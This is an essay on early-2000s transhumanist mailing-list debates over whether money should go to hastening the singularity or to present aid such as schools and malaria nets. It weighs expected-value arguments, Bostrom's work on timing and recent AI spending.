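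Goertzel complained that Yudkowsky had missed his point. He argued that if transhumanists did things the public considers good, more people would listen to them and fund them, so money diverted to good works might do more for transhumanism than money spent on it directly. Yudkowsky replied that outsiders found transhumanism implausible, not uncharitable, so the movement had no such image problem. He dismissed a critical article in a German newspaper, apparently Goertzel's own essay of 2000, saying that such criticism would have to appear at least three times before it counted as an image problem.

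If Yudkowsky was right about the public, building schools in Cambodia would not have won transhumanism many converts. Winning converts would then no longer be a reason to build them, which leaves the reason Goertzel had called his ulterior motive.

Another list member raised practical doubts, asking how many parents would send a child to a school run by a mysterious organisation they had never heard of, and whether critics would accuse it of brainwashing. Goertzel suggested a computer-science institute in a poor country, whose students could work remotely for transhumanists' companies, first as interns and later as paid staff. He had no time to run it but offered to visit occasionally and teach online for free. He thought that serving others, like playing frisbee, would also help keep the people who built AI psychologically balanced.

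### The hungry boat

By that evening the dispute had become more personal. Yudkowsky wrote that he felt a need to do something about starving people in Sudan, that he was doing it by working on AI, and that nothing else he could do would help the world more. Goertzel thought it irrational to be so sure of this, since nobody knew when a singularity would come or what it would be like. He suggested that Yudkowsky might contribute more in the end if he spent a year teaching children in Sudan, because he would understand people better and gain "a healthy respect for indoor plumbing".

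Goertzel explained his unease with a parable. You are on a boat with a lot of hungry people, drifting away from an island only you know about. You are the best on board at both fishing and paddling. Paddling does the most for everyone in the long run, because the island has plenty of food. But if you only paddle, the others will think you are a bit mad and resent you for not catching fish. If you feed them, they will be stronger and friendlier. They may believe you about the island and help you paddle, or notice a current you missed.

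Yudkowsky answered the next day, "Except I'm *not* a great fisherman." He said lots of people were already fishing and nobody was paddling. He also thought the parable worked for a small boat or a tribe of 200, but not for a world of six billion, where somebody would always be annoyed with you.

He sorted plans by how many people they needed. Some work only if everyone on the planet agrees, so they are hopeless. Others, such as the American War of Independence, need a large share of the population. He thought building a seed AI needed only a small team, as long as most people did not become angry enough to shut it down. Brian Atkins had similarly argued that advanced technology made the "lone crusader" more effective than a mass movement.

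Yudkowsky's team has turned out to be much too small. The largest AI companies now employ thousands of people and depend on investors, chip factories, power stations and government tolerance, so building advanced AI looks more like his example of the War of Independence. Goertzel's advice to win people over therefore still looks sound, though he didn't show that running schools was the best way to do it. Sandberg praised the parable and said a "disquieting number" of transhumanists believed in the lone crusader.

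In September 2001, the British science-fiction writer Charlie Stross gave the list a more selfish reason to care about other people's suffering. He warned that impatience with it would hurt the Extropians in the long term, because people with empathy can see trouble coming and avoid it. He cited the public reaction against Monsanto's genetically modified crops, which he blamed partly on the company's clumsiness.

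Goertzel also argued for fishing on the grounds that people who spend some of their time helping others directly learn what helping involves, which would make them better at building an AI that helps people. Yudkowsky replied that if the method needed a programmer like Mother Teresa, "we might as well shoot ourselves now". He wanted a design that would correct its programmer's faults. He thought such a design might work even with Saddam Hussein as its only source of moral content, though he could not prove it. Goertzel's advice would still be an easy precaution, since an afternoon a week in a clinic would delay an AI project very little and might show a programmer that patients do not always want what she expects.

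In this exchange, on 30 April, Samantha Atkins asked how people would live on the way to the singularity. She called her proposal "a productive middle ground" and said she could accept even a story as bleak as asking people to suffer a little longer, provided that supporters knew what the story was and why. Yudkowsky answered, "See my fellow philanthropists over at CARE." He said that specialisation was the hallmark of civilisation. CARE handled food parcels in the short term, Monsanto handled famine in the medium term, and the Singularity Institute handled "a hostile universe" in the long term. He said the Institute might take on a nearer-term problem if its AI work produced something that only the Institute could offer.

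That is a good answer for one small charity, since a group of AI programmers has no special skill at delivering food, but it is weaker for the movement as a whole. A division of labour feeds people only if somebody pays for the food, and a donor who agreed with Brian Atkins would have had no reason to give anything to CARE.

Both sides defended their plans by pointing to the suffering they would relieve. Goertzel wanted to educate poor people now, and Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky wanted to end poverty for good. They disagreed about how soon a singularity would come, how likely it was to help and how much a small donor could do to hasten it. None of them suggested pursuing a singularity that would relieve no suffering. If a singularity were sure to leave suffering unchanged, the case for putting it before food aid would fail by the standard both sides used.

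### Ten years later, with more people fed

A list member called Samael said in December 1998 that they would rather have the singularity ten years later, with many more people happy and well fed, than ten years earlier, with hundreds of thousands dying of easily prevented diseases.

The remark came in an argument about capitalism. Samael agreed that when foreign companies move into a poor country and pay very little, competition for workers eventually raises wages. But Samael wanted rich countries to pay for education there immediately, even if it added $5 to the price of a pair of trainers. Dick Gray answered that a horrible job was far better than no job and starvation. He accused Samael of sacrificing everyone's long-term well-being for short-term happiness that would prove illusory. Gray also blamed the starvation on governments that strangled markets.

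Samael's figure of "hundreds of thousands" was much too low, since about ten million young children were dying each year. Suppose ten years of extra aid would have prevented half of those deaths, saving 50 million children. About 550 million people die of all causes in ten years, at 150,000 deaths a day. If a singularity had better than about a one in eleven chance of ending death, waiting ten years for it would, on average, have led to more deaths than the aid prevented. If it had no chance of ending death, waiting would have led to no extra deaths, and Samael was right.

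But Samael may not have needed to choose. The same post said that the world could feed and educate everyone for a tiny fraction of what it spent on arms. Taking the money from arms budgets would not have delayed AI research by ten years, and might not have delayed it at all.

### What a million dollars might buy

The argument for haste depends on multiplying very large numbers of lives by very small chances. In April 2002, Yudkowsky told the list that it mattered to an altruist whether one person's work could raise the chance of a singularity by a thousandth of a percentage point, but hardly mattered whether that chance was 95 per cent or 5 per cent. With six billion people alive, he valued that increase at about 60,000 lives, and bringing the singularity forward by a day at about 150,000.

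Suppose that giving $1 million has a 1 per cent chance of bringing the singularity forward by one day, and that the singularity has a 50 per cent chance of ending the 150,000 deaths that happen every day. The gift then saves, on average,

0.01 × 0.5 × 150,000 = 750 lives

at about $1,333 each. GiveWell, a research group that evaluates charities, has put the cost of saving a life through its best charities at roughly $3,000 to $6,000 in recent years. At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on something like malaria nets saves 200 people.

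| Use of $1 million | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Hastening a singularity with a 50 per cent chance of ending death | 750 |
| Hastening a singularity that leaves death and suffering unchanged | 0 |
| Hastening the first kind, with an added one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people | −7,250 |
| Malaria nets or a similar programme | 200 |

The third figure is the 750 lives gained minus 8,000 expected deaths, which is one millionth of eight billion.

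Nobody has measured the 1 per cent chance. If it were less than about one in 375, the nets would save more people. Because the event has never happened, no one can tell whether its chance is one in 100 or one in 375. The estimate for nets is uncertain too, but it is based on randomised trials in which nets cut deaths among young children by about a sixth. A donor who cares only about the average number of people saved might still prefer the singularity, but one who distrusts made-up numbers has good reason to prefer the nets.

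Dave Sill told Yudkowsky that he would sound like a Christian zealot if he replaced "Singularity" with "Second Coming". Yudkowsky replied that people had also been willing to die for political freedom, so dedication was not wrong in itself. That is true, but Sill's comparison also shows a problem with multiplying small chances by large benefits. Someone who gives a preacher's promise of eternal life a one-in-a-million chance of being true can multiply that by eight billion souls and conclude that she should send him all her money. Refusing ever to act on small chances would also be a mistake, since it would rule out most medical research and political campaigns. Before relying on a small chance, a donor needs some evidence that her money affects it.

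Sill also thought that most people were happy with the way things were and did not want anyone to sacrifice his life for them. Yudkowsky doubted this, but said that if 90 per cent did want him to butt out, the other 10 per cent were "still clientele enough". That reply would work if he could help only the people who wanted it, but a singularity would affect everyone.

### Speed and safety

In May 2001, Samantha Atkins suggested that humanity would probably be a lot better off if the full singularity did not come within a decade or two. She doubted that anyone could build an AI in that time that would rapidly become superintelligent and also be wise and friendly. In an earlier message, she had warned that a miscalculation would have "completely catastrophic" consequences, and said that improving human beings gradually might better preserve traits such as compassion.

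Brian Atkins asked whether we weren't already living in a catastrophe, with 150,000 people dying every day. He told her to multiply that by the ten years she wanted and consider whether just keeping the survivors from being "freaked out" was worth so many deaths.

Those 550 million deaths would be 9 per cent of the people alive in 2001. But Samantha Atkins was worried about more than the survivors' nerves. Even if a successful singularity were certain to end death, waiting ten years would on average save more people than would die during the delay if it lowered the risk of killing everyone by more than nine percentage points. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had called it a coin flip whether the Powers would treat us kindly, so by his estimate there was room to lower the risk by much more than that. He opposed waiting because he expected a nanotechnology war in the meantime.

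Bostrom set out the general argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that if people could settle the group of galaxies we live in, with each star supporting ten billion of them, every second of delay would lose about a hundred trillion possible lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of those possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

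That figure depends on counting people who do not yet exist. One per cent of the eight billion people alive today is 80 million. If 75,000 people die for each day of delay (half of 150,000, as in the calculation above), saving 80 million justifies a delay of about three years. Bringing the singularity forward by a year would therefore lose more lives than it saved, on average, if it raised the risk of killing everyone by more than about a third of a percentage point. People who count only the living should still want care, but not a delay of millions of years, because everyone they hoped to save would be dead by then.

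Bostrom's argument for safety does not depend on the singularity relieving anyone's present suffering. By his calculation, a future full of happy people would be a vast success even if everyone now alive kept suffering until they died. Many people, including Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, are unsure how much such distant lives should count. In an exchange published by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014), he admits that he and GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future, and explains that he had found it hard to convey what he thought.

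In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the question from the point of view of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing, which affects everyone, so he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach the necessary ability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full.

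Comparing a singularity to risky surgery works only if the surgery treats the disease. If people still aged and died after a singularity, they would have taken the risk for nothing. And unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery, a child in Chad has no say in what an AI company in California does.

Yudkowsky now thinks that hastening the singularity would certainly kill everyone. In April 2001, he already feared an AI with goals that people would regard as "blatantly worthless and stupid", though not one with strange but wonderful goals (Yudkowsky, 2001, *Friendly AI*).

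In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute together, call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than a few of the most advanced AI chips without international monitoring. The institute now asks governments to prevent a singularity, although Brian Atkins had wanted people to fund it because he thought it would bring one sooner.

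If Yudkowsky is right about the danger of superintelligence, hastening it would save none of the 150,000 people who die each day. Someone who thinks he was right in 2001 but is wrong now has to explain why the risk is lower than he believes, because citing the daily deaths again does not address that risk.

### What is neglected now?

Rich countries gave a little over $50 billion in official aid in 2001. If that was twenty thousand times what people spent on the singularity, they spent about $2.6 million on it. Spending on AI now exceeds official aid. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Official aid was about $212 billion in 2024 and fell to roughly $175 billion in 2025, when the United States closed its aid agency, USAID.

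Most of the companies' money goes on both running AI for customers and building better systems, so not all of it hastens a singularity. But if a tenth of the 2026 figure does, that is over a third of official aid. Yudkowsky complained in 2001 that the share was far below 1 per cent.

This changes what a donor can achieve. If progress towards the singularity is proportional to spending, an extra $1 million on top of $650 billion a year brings it forward by about 49 seconds. If the singularity has a 50 per cent chance of ending death, that saves about 42 people, at nearly $24,000 each. If only a tenth of the spending contributes and the donor's million is part of that tenth, it saves about 420. The same money spent on the nets saves 200. Funding the singularity therefore saves between about a fifth and twice as many people as the nets, rather than Brian Atkins's "infinitely more". These figures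 don't subtract the risk of killing people, and they are probably generous even so, since doubling a huge budget rarely doubles the speed of research.

Yudkowsky's principle that donors should look for good work that few others pay for is still sound, but it no longer favours hastening the singularity, because AI companies have investors to pay for that. It now favours both research on making AI safe, which gets a small fraction of what companies spend on making it more capable, and aid programmes that have lost their funding. He and Goertzel were on opposite sides of these two causes in 2001. "See my fellow philanthropists over at CARE" is a weaker answer now that governments are giving such charities less money.

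### Is the singularity an excuse?

Critics have long suspected that people who talk about a singularity use it to avoid doing anything about present problems. One of the earliest, Sandberg, wrote on the Extropians' own mailing list on 30 April 2001 that he would like some discussions of present problems that did not end with someone saying the singularity would make those problems irrelevant. He did not think hunger, poverty or religious hatred was beyond human ability to solve, even then, and he suggested removing customs barriers and using the internet to bring education to people under oppressive governments.

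He also doubted that a friendly superintelligence would solve such problems just by existing. If it declared the war on drugs a mistake, would politicians change their minds, or would they pass bills against it? He concluded that people should take radical possibilities into account but not rely on them. Two weeks later, he complained that the idea draws people away from present concerns "with its glorius light" and then blinds them. Samantha Atkins quoted this passage and partly agreed with it.

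In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance get their emotional force from the traditional attributes of God, which are omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness. He thinks that whatever sense these words have comes from more ordinary things that people can work for now through democratic politics, such as reliable knowledge, freely chosen health care and shared wealth. He sees nothing to gain in giving up "the urgencies of today" for an idealised future when so many people still lack basic necessities.

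Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, accepted superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as "a perfect summary of what we want and need" and asked how we can achieve them. Carrico (2009), who quotes the passage in *achievement of superlative futurology*, answered that they are not the kind of thing that anyone achieves.

Carrico's objection is fair if superabundance means freedom from every limit, since no one could tell when we had reached it. But ending child deaths from malaria is a definite goal, and whether better technology would help us reach it is a question about medicine and politics. Neither Carrico's comparison with religion nor Anissimov's enthusiasm settles that question. A supporter who wants to answer Carrico should say which diseases she expects AI to cure, by when, and who will pay for the treatment.

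Some problems may also be too urgent to wait for a singularity. The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder argues in *No time for the singularity* that climate change sets a hard deadline for transforming the world, whether or not we are ready. Even a singularity that was certain to arrive in 2035 and cure everything would come too late for a child who is dying of malaria now.

Yudkowsky rejected the charge of idleness, writing in December 2001 that only someone clueless could think the idea of a singularity led to passivity. He had given up a good deal for it himself. Someone who works long hours on a project she believes will end poverty is not ignoring the poor, even if she turns out to be mistaken. People can also help the poor now and work on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky helped run, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to malaria prevention and other global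 health work, and hundreds of millions to reducing risks from AI.

These examples show that hope for a singularity need not make people idle, but they don't show how often it does. Most people who read about the singularity never work on it, and nobody seems to have compared their charitable giving with that of similar people. The charge is easier to judge one person at a time. If a woman turns down an appeal for $5,000 for malaria nets because she thinks AI matters more, we can ask what she did with the money. She made a defensible bet if she gave it to AI safety research, but she was using the singularity as an excuse if she kept it.
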